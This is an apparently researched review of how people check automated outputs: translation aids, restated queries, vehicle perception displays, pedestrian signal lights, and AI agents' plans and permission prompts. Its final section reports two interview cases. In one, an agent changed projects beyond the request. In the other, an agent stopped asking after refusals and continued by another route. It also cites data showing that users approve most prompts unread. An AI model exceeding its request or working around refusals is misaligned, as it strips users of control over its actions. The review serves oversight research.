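Mehandru and colleagues showed 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions alongside Google Translate's Chinese versions. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence. They did this first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty-five saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a quality estimate, an automated rating of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was accurate and how much harm it might cause.

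The back-translation group caught far more of the harmful errors. For a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics, 94 per cent of physicians with a back-translation withheld the faulty Chinese version, compared with 53 per cent of those with a quality estimate. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent. The gap was smaller for the most dangerous mistranslation, which concerned epilepsy drugs, at 97 and 80 per cent. Neither aid helped much with a less risky error in the translation of a warning to avoid certain painkillers, which only 31 and 23 per cent caught.

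The software's quality estimates explain much of the gap. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate clinical risk, the software put two in its best category and five in the middle one, so a physician who followed the label had good reason to hand most of them over.

Over all 28 sentences, though, physicians improved more with the quality estimate than with back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that rises with each correct decision and falls with each wrong one, in proportion to the physician's stated confidence. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality estimate, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change. The quality-estimate group did better on accurate translations, presumably because physicians with a back-translation rejected some sound Chinese sentences when the English came back garbled, or approved them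 with less confidence.

Some false alarms may be acceptable when the alternative is a wrong dose, but that depends partly on how common errors are. The study deliberately included many error-prone sentences, and nearly a third carried at least a moderate risk. Earlier research that Mehandru and colleagues cite found potentially harmful errors in only 8 per cent of Chinese sentences and 2 per cent of Spanish ones. With fewer errors to catch, false alarms would make up a larger share of the translations that doctors withhold.

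### Question-and-answer tables and other aids

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants judged whether Spanish translations of 20 English sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review them first. They then reconsidered each judgement with one of the four aids. Bilingual annotators had classed ten of the translations as safe and ten as unsafe.

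Two of the aids assessed the translation directly. One highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish text, and the other was a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by a large language model. The third was a back-translation.

The fourth was a question-and-answer table. A language model generates questions from the original English and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. The table shows the two answers side by side, in orange if they are the same or nearly the same and in blue if they differ. For the jacket sentence, the questions might be "Who forgot a jacket?" and "What kind of jacket?" This saves the reader from comparing two whole sentences and draws attention to details. But if "clara" is back-translated as "light", both answers to the second question will be "light", and the table will show the error as a match.

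The accuracy figures in the table below are percentages of decisions. The last two columns cover decisions made with the aid. Without any aid, participants accepted 49.1 per cent of the unsafe translations and rejected 26.7 per cent of the safe ones.

| Aid | Correct before aid | Correct with aid | Unsafe translations accepted | Safe translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 45.4 | 24.7 |
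| Model-written explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 37.8 | 19.5 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 31.3 | 15.2 |

The question-and-answer group made the most correct decisions, but it was also the most accurate before seeing the aid. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for back-translation, and the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The improvement from error highlights was not significant either. The highlights marked Spanish words that the participants could not read, and one participant called them useless because they didn't show what those words meant.

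Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean switching from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing an aid. This happened in 13.3 per cent of decisions with model-written explanations, 10.0 per cent with highlights, 7.8 per cent with question-and-answer tables and 7.2 per cent with back-translation. Over-reliance in the more usual sense of accepting a wrong output was far more common. Even the best-performing group accepted nearly a third of the unsafe translations.

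Participants gave explanations, back-translation and question-and-answer tables the same average helpfulness score, 4.39 out of 5, so their ratings did not show which aid worked best. Despite that score, people who read the explanations rejected slightly more safe translations than participants did without any aid.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave participants different tasks. A physician who noticed a suspicious back-translation could withhold the Chinese text, and a participant in the COVID-19 study could ask for a review. Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to find English that the program would translate correctly, without knowing what had caused the error. Back-translation can reveal that something is wrong without showing the writer how to fix it.

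The studies also differed in the errors they tested. Most of the Czech and Estonian translations were already good, which left little room for improvement. The physicians saw real machine errors in sentences that the researchers had chosen partly for their difficulty. The COVID-19 study used human translations into which software had inserted errors, mostly by altering or omitting something important. An inserted error is probably more likely to appear in the back-translation than a confusion like "light", since a Spanish word for "severe" in place of "mild" will normally be translated back as "severe". Ki and colleagues' results may therefore overstate how many natural errors a back-translation reveals.

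Greater confidence in a translation the writer cannot read is appropriate if the translation is good, but in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, confidence hardly varied with quality. Back-translation also doesn't always reassure people. When asked about using the tools in clinical work, physicians in the back-translation group rated their confidence at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the quality-estimate group. One plausible explanation is that people judge the translation by how the returned English looks, so garbled English lowers their confidence and smooth English raises it.

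In all three experiments, participants had no other way to check the translation before deciding. The results therefore support back-translation for someone who would otherwise guess, but they don't show what happens when it replaces a better check, such as a call to a bilingual colleague.

### Putting a database query into words

People who ask a computer to analyse data face much the same problem. A language model can turn their question into a database query, a spreadsheet formula or a short program, but many of them cannot read the result. Unlike Spanish, code is made of commands with defined meanings, so software can describe it by fixed rules and doesn't need a second model to interpret it.

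Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built such a system for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It splits a query into clauses, puts each clause into words and lists the steps in the order in which the database carries them out. The SQL command "SELECT", for example, becomes "Return". Suppose a manager asks, "Which customers bought the most last year?" An invented description in this style might read:

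1. From the orders table
2. Keep the records where the year is 2025
3. Group the records by customer
4. Sort the records based on the number of orders, highest first
5. Return the customer name

A manager who wanted to know who spent the most will see the mistake in the fourth step without knowing any SQL. They can change "number of orders" to "total amount", and the software will update only that part of the query. The software makes simple changes, such as a different column name, by rule and passes more complicated ones to a language model. The description of the second step is less helpful because it accurately names the column "year", but the manager can't tell whether that is the year of the order or of the delivery.

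On a standard set of database questions, corrections through this system raised the share of correct queries from 57.6 to 97.9 per cent. The higher figure is an upper bound, because the "user" was a script that used the right answer to find and correct every wrong step in each query. This is equivalent to setting *d*, the chance that a person notices a misreading, to 1 in the small model. The query generator was also old, so current ones would leave less to correct.

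Tian and colleagues then tested their system with 24 people. In the same amount of time, participants correctly completed almost twice as many tasks with it as with a system that offered corrections in drop-down menus, and almost four times as many as with one that asked yes-or-no questions about columns. They also reported more confidence. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't separate the benefit of reading the steps from the benefit of being able to edit them.

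### Restating a spreadsheet calculation

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) used a similar description mainly to teach people how to phrase requests. Their spreadsheet tool passed a typed request to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and ran the resulting program without showing it. The tool then analysed the program and restated it as a list of steps that the user could edit and submit as a new request. They call this grounded abstraction matching. "Grounded" means that the wording comes from the code, and "abstraction matching" means finding the level of detail at which a request works.

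Participants also used the steps to find misreadings. One task was to count how many Super Bowls, American football's championship games, New Orleans had won. For several participants, the model instead counted the games New Orleans had hosted. The answer was a plausible number, so there was little sign of the error in it. The restatement began "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and one participant said she saw the problem immediately and directed the system to the "Winner" column.

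The steps also helped people recognise a partly correct answer. When a task required houses that met three conditions, the model often applied only one or two. The 12 participants who saw restatements were more likely to keep such a result and add what was missing. Across all tasks, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times among the 12 who instead received general advice on writing requests.

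This did not make them measurably more successful. Everyone in both groups completed every task, and neither the time taken nor the number of attempts differed significantly. Because nobody failed, the experiment could not show whether restatements lead people to accept fewer wrong results. The tables also had only about 25 rows, few enough to check by eye. A restatement would matter more in a table of thousands. Participants said the steps increased their trust in the results, but the study didn't establish whether they trusted correct results more than incorrect ones.

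Liu and colleagues also tested whether the wording was precise enough for users to resubmit as a request. They fed the restatements back into Codex and ran the new code, which produced the same output about 85 per cent of the time. Some of the difficulty came from making the wording readable. The model handled the programming term "string" well, but most spreadsheet users would not understand it, so the researchers used "text" instead. Python also counts positions from zero, so its "position 1" is what most people call the second item. The tool had to add one before showing a position to the user and subtract one before sending it back to the model. It could not produce a restatement at all for 13 of the 159 requests.

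### Choices that nobody describes

Many people now analyse data with a general chatbot, which may explain its calculations or just show the result. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, observed 20 people with no training in data analysis or design as they made charts with ChatGPT in 60 sessions. The study shows what users can miss without descriptions of the code, though it did not test such descriptions.

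Two participants asked for the trend in film budgets and takings over the years and received line charts that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's films for one chart and added them up for the other. A single word, "average" or "total", would have identified the difference. Neither calculation is wrong, so there was no error message and neither chart looked odd.

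ChatGPT gave at least a basic account of the variables and visual elements for 66 per cent of the 178 charts. A few of these accounts were wrong, and in some replies it referred to colour-coding that the chart did not have. Fluent text can therefore misdescribe a chart, though this is less of a risk when fixed rules derive the text from the code.

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 on average. Several saw ChatGPT following their instructions as a sign that they could trust it. Some voiced doubts in the interviews, but Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data in the 60 sessions, mostly by asking how ChatGPT had calculated something. Most of these users would probably never have seen a description of the calculation if they had needed to request it.

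## Displays of what an automated vehicle has perceived

Throughout a drive, some cars automatically display what their software has detected. The driver can compare the display with the road ahead without specialist knowledge, but this takes time, and at 30 mph a car travels about 27 metres in two seconds.

### From sensor data to a drawing

Cameras, and in many cars radar or laser scanners, supply the raw data. Detection software picks out objects in the data, and classification software labels each one, for example as a pedestrian or a vehicle. A prediction step estimates where the objects will move, and a planning step sets the car's own path and speed. Another program draws some of these results on the display.

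The display may put a box around each object or colour every pixel by the type of object it belongs to, which is called semantic segmentation. Brandt (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, suggests that coloured pixels may be more transparent because they are closer to how the detection software works.

*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) described centre-screen displays like those in Tesla and Mercedes cars as the state of the art. The researchers' goal was a windscreen overlay that marks the objects themselves. Head-up displays then on sale covered only part of the windscreen, so experiments with full overlays test a display that was not yet on sale.

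Suppose a pedestrian is standing beside a parked van. If the software misses her, the screen shows the van and an empty pavement, as it would if nobody were there. If it detects her with low confidence, the screen may show the same pedestrian icon it would show for a near-certain detection. If it detects her correctly but the planner assumes she will wait, the icon doesn't show that the car won't slow down.

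Designers can add colours for uncertainty and a line for the planned path, but they can't draw a pedestrian the software has missed. Colley and colleagues argue that drivers can see such failures directly, because an object without colour is one the car hasn't detected. But the driver has to see the pedestrian first, and only then can learn from the display that the car hasn't detected her.

### Effects on trust and awareness

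Colley and colleagues tested the coloured scene on 32 licensed drivers, who watched five videos of the same 50-second city ride. One video had no display. In the other four, the colours appeared either on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard or directly over the objects outside, and marked either only moving objects or both moving objects and signposts.

Participants scored 19.6 for situation awareness (their grasp of what was around them and what would happen next) with the fullest overlay and 16.3 without a display. Average trust was 5.17 with that overlay and 4.29 without a display, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Colley and colleagues report that the tablet, which resembles the screens in production cars, did not significantly improve trust or awareness over having no display, and that participants found it more mentally demanding than the overlay.

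The awareness scores come from a questionnaire, so they measure how well people felt they understood the scene. Someone who has overlooked a cyclist can still feel fully informed.

Later experiments also displayed the car's predictions and plans. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) showed 238 people a video of a real drive in a prototype. Displaying the car's planned path increased trust, and displaying the predicted paths of other vehicles increased perceived safety. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* (Colley, Rädler and Glimmann) compared displays of all three among 216 people and found signs of overtrust. Participants who disliked a visualisation also judged the car's abilities to be worse, so a display can change people's opinion of the driving even when the driving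 is the same.

Trust may also grow with repetition. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of real commutes twice a day for three days. The videos had overlays generated by vision software that could, for example, label a cyclist as a pedestrian. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, although participants had mixed reactions to the unstable pedestrian detection. They may have learned which errors were harmless or just got used to the mistakes, and trust ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

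A less detailed report can keep people calm by hiding the system's errors. In *A Transparency Paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) took 39 people on three rides in a virtual-reality car that announced what it had detected and why it was stopping or changing lanes. On one ride, 1 of 22 detailed announcements was wrong, calling a car a "van". On another, 12 of 24 were wrong. On the third, the car used only vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hide that kind of mistake. The car drove safely on all three rides. Passengers rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

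| Announcements | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt about as safe with the vague announcements as with the mostly accurate ones. Vague wording lowers *r*, the chance that a report shows a misreading, and these passengers had no way of knowing that it did. That may not matter to someone who can't take the wheel, but a driver who is supposed to supervise the car loses evidence that its perception is poor.

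### Showing how certain the car is

The 2023 paper by Colley and colleagues summarises two driving experiments from 2013 that tested displays of uncertainty. Beller and colleagues showed a simple symbol with human features when the automation reached its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision and had higher awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show the car's level of certainty. Drivers who saw the bars also took over sooner but trusted the automation less.

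Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they did not show what caused the uncertainty. Lower trust may also have been appropriate. Takeovers improved in both experiments, while trust rose in one and fell in the other, so a trust rating is a poor guide to whether a display makes driving safer.

*Automation Transparency*, a simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, found that drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of displayed uncertainty and became more aware of the situation. Reading the instrument panel takes a driver's eyes off the road, so Kunze and colleagues also tried a light strip at the edge of the driver's vision and a vibrating seat, which left people more attention for the road.

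People may ignore a constant indicator, as Okamura and Yamada found in their drone study. Uncertainty displays also depend on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, so software that misses a pedestrian altogether may have no uncertain detection to display.

### When the car misses a hazard and gives no warning

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car was partly automated, so the driver remained responsible for watching the road. Each driver had one of four windscreen designs: no display, coloured boxes around detected objects, a green line for the planned path, or both boxes and line. Each driver encountered six failures, including one in which a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. During these failures, the display omitted the expected box, showed a path that ran through the hazard, or did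 both, and no alarm sounded.

Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Showing the planned path alone raised them by about 16 points compared with no display, and showing the path with boxes raised them by about 21. Drivers gave these ratings after the failures, so the displays raised trust even though the displayed path had just run into a hazard. Drivers may have valued being able to see the failure coming, but the ratings don't separate trust in the display from trust in the driving.

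Self-rated awareness, by contrast, was highest with boxes alone, significantly above both no display and the combined display. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combination gave drivers too much to look at.

Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the failures, and the type of display made no significant difference to their success. In a further analysis, the displays were associated with higher awareness, which was in turn associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may itself have raised the rating.

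The lack of a direct effect is also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that the study had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. They also cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve takeovers after failures that came without warning. All 48 drivers had practised with one such failure beforehand, so they were probably more alert than people on an ordinary commute.

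Results from real vehicles are more favourable than those from simulators. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites studies in real vehicles in which displays of the detected situation and the planned path improved usefulness and user experience and helped keep trust at an appropriate level. These results support showing the information, but they don't establish how often a driver would notice a pedestrian that the vehicle had missed.

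### Lights that tell pedestrians a car will stop

Pedestrians judge an approaching car by its speed and distance, and sometimes by a glance or wave from the driver. An automated car may have no attentive driver, so an external display can instead use a light, symbol, text or sound to indicate that the car will yield. Such a display may be most useful when the car's movement is ambiguous.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested a light that signals that a car will yield. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 wore motion-tracking glasses and physically walked across a virtual one-lane road in a room-sized simulator. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a bend at 30 mph and they decided whether to cross. A band of light on the car pulsed white most of the times the car was going to yield, and participants had read beforehand what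 the pulsing meant.

Each person completed 36 trials before the first failure. The car yielded with the light on in 18 of them, yielded without it in 6 and drove on without it in 12. The car therefore yielded every time the light was on, but only one time in three without it.

When the light worked, it had its intended effects. People stepped into the road earlier, felt less at risk, trusted the car more and found its behaviour easier to understand than in trials where the car yielded without the light.

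In trial 37 the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived a little under three seconds later. Thirty-five per cent of participants walked onto the road. They started almost as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car was not slowing down. Some were more than a metre into the lane when the car hit them.

Participants had also seen unlit cars drive past at the same speed 12 times, and hardly anyone had been on the road when one passed. This figure is low partly because the analysis left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that did not yield. Still, the car's motion had almost always been enough to keep the other 53 on the pavement until the light contradicted it.

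In normal trials, every lit car also slowed down, so people did not have to choose between trusting the light and trusting the car's speed. The light was easier to read than a gradual change of speed, and people who followed it could cross sooner. In the 18 lit trials, they could stop checking the speed without penalty.

The light came on a second before the car began to brake for one group and a second after for the other, by which time the car had already slowed by 5 to 7 mph. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to mislead more people, but the groups did not differ significantly at the first failure. People in the late group had always been able to confirm the light from the braking, but many still set off without that confirmation.

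Average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after the failure and recovered almost immediately. Kaleefathullah and colleagues note that Holländer and colleagues saw the same drop and recovery in a 2019 experiment with misleading symbols. When the light failed again in trial 50, nobody in the early group walked onto the road, but some people in the late group did. Kaleefathullah and colleagues speculate that the early light gave people enough time to learn to wait and check.

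A light that works correctly can still mislead someone. A car may light up because it is stopping for another pedestrian or at a crossing further on, and a person standing closer may assume that the message is for them. The light correctly shows that the car plans to stop, but not whom it is stopping for. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may not be meant for them, and they expect automatic emergency braking to reduce the harm when someone steps out anyway.

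The figure on public roads could differ from 35 per cent. The simulator had no sound, only one car approached at a time, and a virtual car can't injure anyone. The researchers had also made the light brighter after some people in pilot tests failed to notice it. Pedestrians on a real street get no briefing, and Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite work suggesting that untrained people may overlook light strips on a car. But someone who lives among such cars might see a light work correctly thousands of times before it first misleads them, while these participants had seen it work in only 18 trials and a short practice session.

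## Showing a plan for approval before an AI agent acts

An AI agent can usually show the user what it intends to do and wait for approval. It seldom faces a deadline as short as the one in the crossing experiment, where pedestrians had under three seconds to decide whether to trust a light. A user who notices that the agent has misunderstood the request can correct it before it sends an email or takes any other action.

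### From the request to the permission prompt

On Monday 5 October someone types to an agent, "Clear my Thursday afternoon so I can prepare for the board meeting." The agent may first ask a clarifying question, such as whether it can decline meetings that other people organised. It then shows a plan preview:

1. Find every meeting on Thursday 8 October between 12:00 and 18:00
2. Move the ones you organised to the next time when all guests are free
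3. Decline the others
4. Email the guests to explain

The user can approve the plan, change it or reject it. After approval, the agent carries out the steps, but it may stop to show a permission prompt, which asks about a single action, such as "Send this email to 14 people?" According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its programming agent, Claude Code, showed these prompts by default before it ran a command or modified a file.

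Programming agents made the planning stage familiar as "plan mode". Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for Microsoft Excel and, in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe how it differs from the plan modes of several existing products. Claude Code and Cursor present clarifying questions as multiple-choice cards and require an answer to each. The Excel prototype takes answers in the chat and never repeats a question the user has skipped. If it needs the missing answer, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan.

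The prototype limits a plan to seven steps of one sentence each. Users can rewrite, delete or reorder the steps, or run the plan up to a chosen step and inspect the workbook before continuing. Kumar and colleagues gave the planning to a separate agent that can read the workbook but has no tools for changing it. In early trials, a single agent with instructions for both planning and carrying out the plan had sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning.

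### What a plan shows and what it leaves out

A paraphrase of the calendar request might be "You want Thursday afternoon free to prepare for the board meeting." The user would agree with that and learn nothing. The plan shows that the agent has taken the request to cover every meeting, including one with Dana that the user meant to keep. It also shows that the agent assumes the afternoon begins at noon. The order of the steps matters too, because this agent will move meetings before it tells anyone why.

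All of these details raise *r*, the chance that the report shows a misreading. But the agent writes the plan before doing the work, so the plan can't show everything. Step 4 doesn't include the text of the email or the fact that one of the guests is a client, and step 2 doesn't cover what happens if no time suits everybody.

A longer plan could cover more of this, but it would lower *d*, the chance that the user notices a misreading the plan shows. The Excel prototype leaves out technical details to keep the plan readable. Even with a four-line plan, a user who reads only the first line will miss that the agent is about to decline other people's meetings.

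### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people who can intervene in an agent's work get better results and trust it more accurately. The study gave 248 participants six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's initial plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan).

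The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could supervise its execution. Participants who supervised saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. One group could do both and another could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, so its error rate is out of date, but how people responded to its flawed plans is of more lasting interest.

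Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted a judgement of the plan as right if the participant trusted a plan that the researchers had rated five out of five, or distrusted one rated lower.

| What participants could do | Average plan quality (out of 5) | Right about the plan | Correct results | Right about the result |
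|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither edit nor supervise | 3.8 | 51% | 54% | 66% |
| Supervise execution | 3.8 | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 50% | 47% | 64% |
| Edit and supervise | 3.7 | 50% | 56% | 65% |

The last column excludes tasks where editing had made the plan worse. User involvement did not significantly improve either kind of trust judgement, and the overall share of correct results did not differ significantly between the four groups.

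Participants came close to trusting every plan, which would have made them right about half of the plans. Among those who could not edit, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and group, and 81 to 97 per cent trusted each correct one. The flawed plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, and He and colleagues suggest that this plausibility misled people. One participant reported leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine".

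The scoring makes participants look somewhat more gullible than they were. The currency plan included both exchanges the user had asked for, but in a single step, and the software turned each step into exactly one action, so the agent made only one exchange. Because the plan accurately described what the user wanted, participants could find this flaw only by remembering a rule from the tutorial. The credit card plan scored three out of five, but the agent working alone got the right result from it 78 per cent of the time. People who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, though the study counted them as wrong.

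The Japan trip had the opposite problem. Its plan was correct, but the agent working alone succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, mostly because it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the study, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail. Approving the plan could not have prevented these mistakes, because the agent made them later.

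Intervention helped where participants could see the fault and repair it. When they could edit the currency plan, the share of correct results rose from zero to 10–13 per cent, because a few of them split the overloaded step. Supervising the execution of the Japan trip raised the success rate from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent.

Editing also damaged sound plans. Average quality fell for all three correct plans and for the television repair. If a plan already had five out of five, edits could only lower its rating or leave it unchanged. But some edits did practical harm. In the alarm task, participants who could not edit the plan got the right alarms 95 or 89 per cent of the time, compared with 75 or 82 per cent for those who could.

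Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. Despite their doubts, they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. He and colleagues found that supervising execution helped more consistently than editing the plan. They recommend involving users according to the task instead of asking for the same checks every time.

### Planning a spreadsheet

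A plan can also help people work out what they want, a use that the small model of uncorrected misreadings leaves out. Kumar and colleagues tested their Excel prototype in February 2026 with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar task with the same assistant without it. The tasks were open-ended. Participants either built a budget and a schedule, or used a dataset to plan a holiday and choose a film.

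The clarifying questions had the clearest effect. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked, and 44 per cent of the requirements they stated in plan mode came in those answers. Only 14 per cent of the requirements came after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41 per cent without plan mode. Participants also took an average of 1.4 turns to refine the finished spreadsheet, instead of 2.2, but the whole task took 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8.

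Most participants preferred plan mode. They rated it higher for enjoyment, communicating what they wanted and steering the tool, particularly when creating something from scratch. Participants who analysed data and those who liked to look at a result and adjust it were more ambivalent.

The finished workbooks contained similar kinds of information, though people created more tables without plan mode. With plan mode, 19 of the 24 participants said the spreadsheet was what they had been aiming for, and without it 20 did. These answers don't support Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that spreadsheets made with plan mode needed less refinement because planning brought them closer to participants' goals. The questions may instead have prompted people to ask early for things they would otherwise have asked for later.

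Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and just 2 edited it directly on the screen. Yet 14 spoke well of being able to edit and rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such controls have value even when nobody uses them, because they improve the experience of working with the agent. This benefit comes with a risk for oversight, since a person can feel in control of a plan they have barely examined. The researchers themselves raise the possibility of automation bias.

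The study provides little evidence on whether a plan exposes misreadings. The researchers counted each workbook's features but did not check for errors, and they planted no mistakes in the plans. They work for Microsoft, which has since released plan mode in Excel, and their tutorial demonstrated the new controls only for plan mode, which may have influenced the ratings.

### Approving actions one at a time

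After approving a plan, a user may face dozens of permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 software developers how they handle these prompts. The study examined whether developers who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it takes while writing that code. A command can delete data, for example, without leaving a trace in the finished program.

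Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance. Across the whole sample, the share who often approved an agent's action without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36 per cent for accessing the internet and connected tools.

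Code is easier to check than a command because a developer can study the changed lines at leisure, whereas a prompt to approve a command interrupts other work and requires them to predict what the command will do. Developers who regularly inspected the changed lines were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that comparing the old and new code gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

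Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more cautious about approving their actions. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

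Developers in the survey also gave their reasons for stepping in while an agent was working. The most common, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half stepped in because it had changed more than they requested, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. Permission prompts are poorly suited to the more common problems, because a prompt such as "Run this command?" shows one action but not the interpretation of the task that led to it.

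*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the request did not cover. Another practitioner refused several prompts in a row. The agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

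Salerno and colleagues then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. Many looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77 per cent) and at requests they hadn't expected (64 per cent). A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

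### What an approval rate can show

Usage logs aren't distorted by faulty memory or self-flattery. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic sees this high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

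The approval rate alone does not show whether users are reading the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which should be refused. A user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97 per cent. So does a user who refuses 30 at random without reading any, but that user will stop only about one of the bad requests on average.

Judging whether people review an agent's requests carefully requires knowing which requests they should have refused. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

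This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, and it gives an estimate of *d* for dangerous commands. It probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose, and developers say they take more care when a request could do damage. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. Still, a developer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to catch even half of such commands.

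Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a revision. In He and colleagues' study, participants changed many plans but still trusted most of the flawed ones.

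Other logs record how often people let an agent act without their approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a company study of millions of interactions. Blockchain News reports that new users in the study let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

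The study treats the change as growing trust, and the interruptions suggest that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work. However, users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead, so more interruptions need not mean closer supervision. The company's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the shift may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste as they learn the product.

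Surveys can explain users' choices, whereas logs only count them. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or harmless action without close review can be sensible. Salerno and colleagues found that people also approve actions because they are tired or have a deadline, and they warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. An agent that learned from such approvals could treat a tired user's click as permanent permission. But survey answers depend on what each respondent means by "close review", and surveys can't establish how many bad requests people approve.

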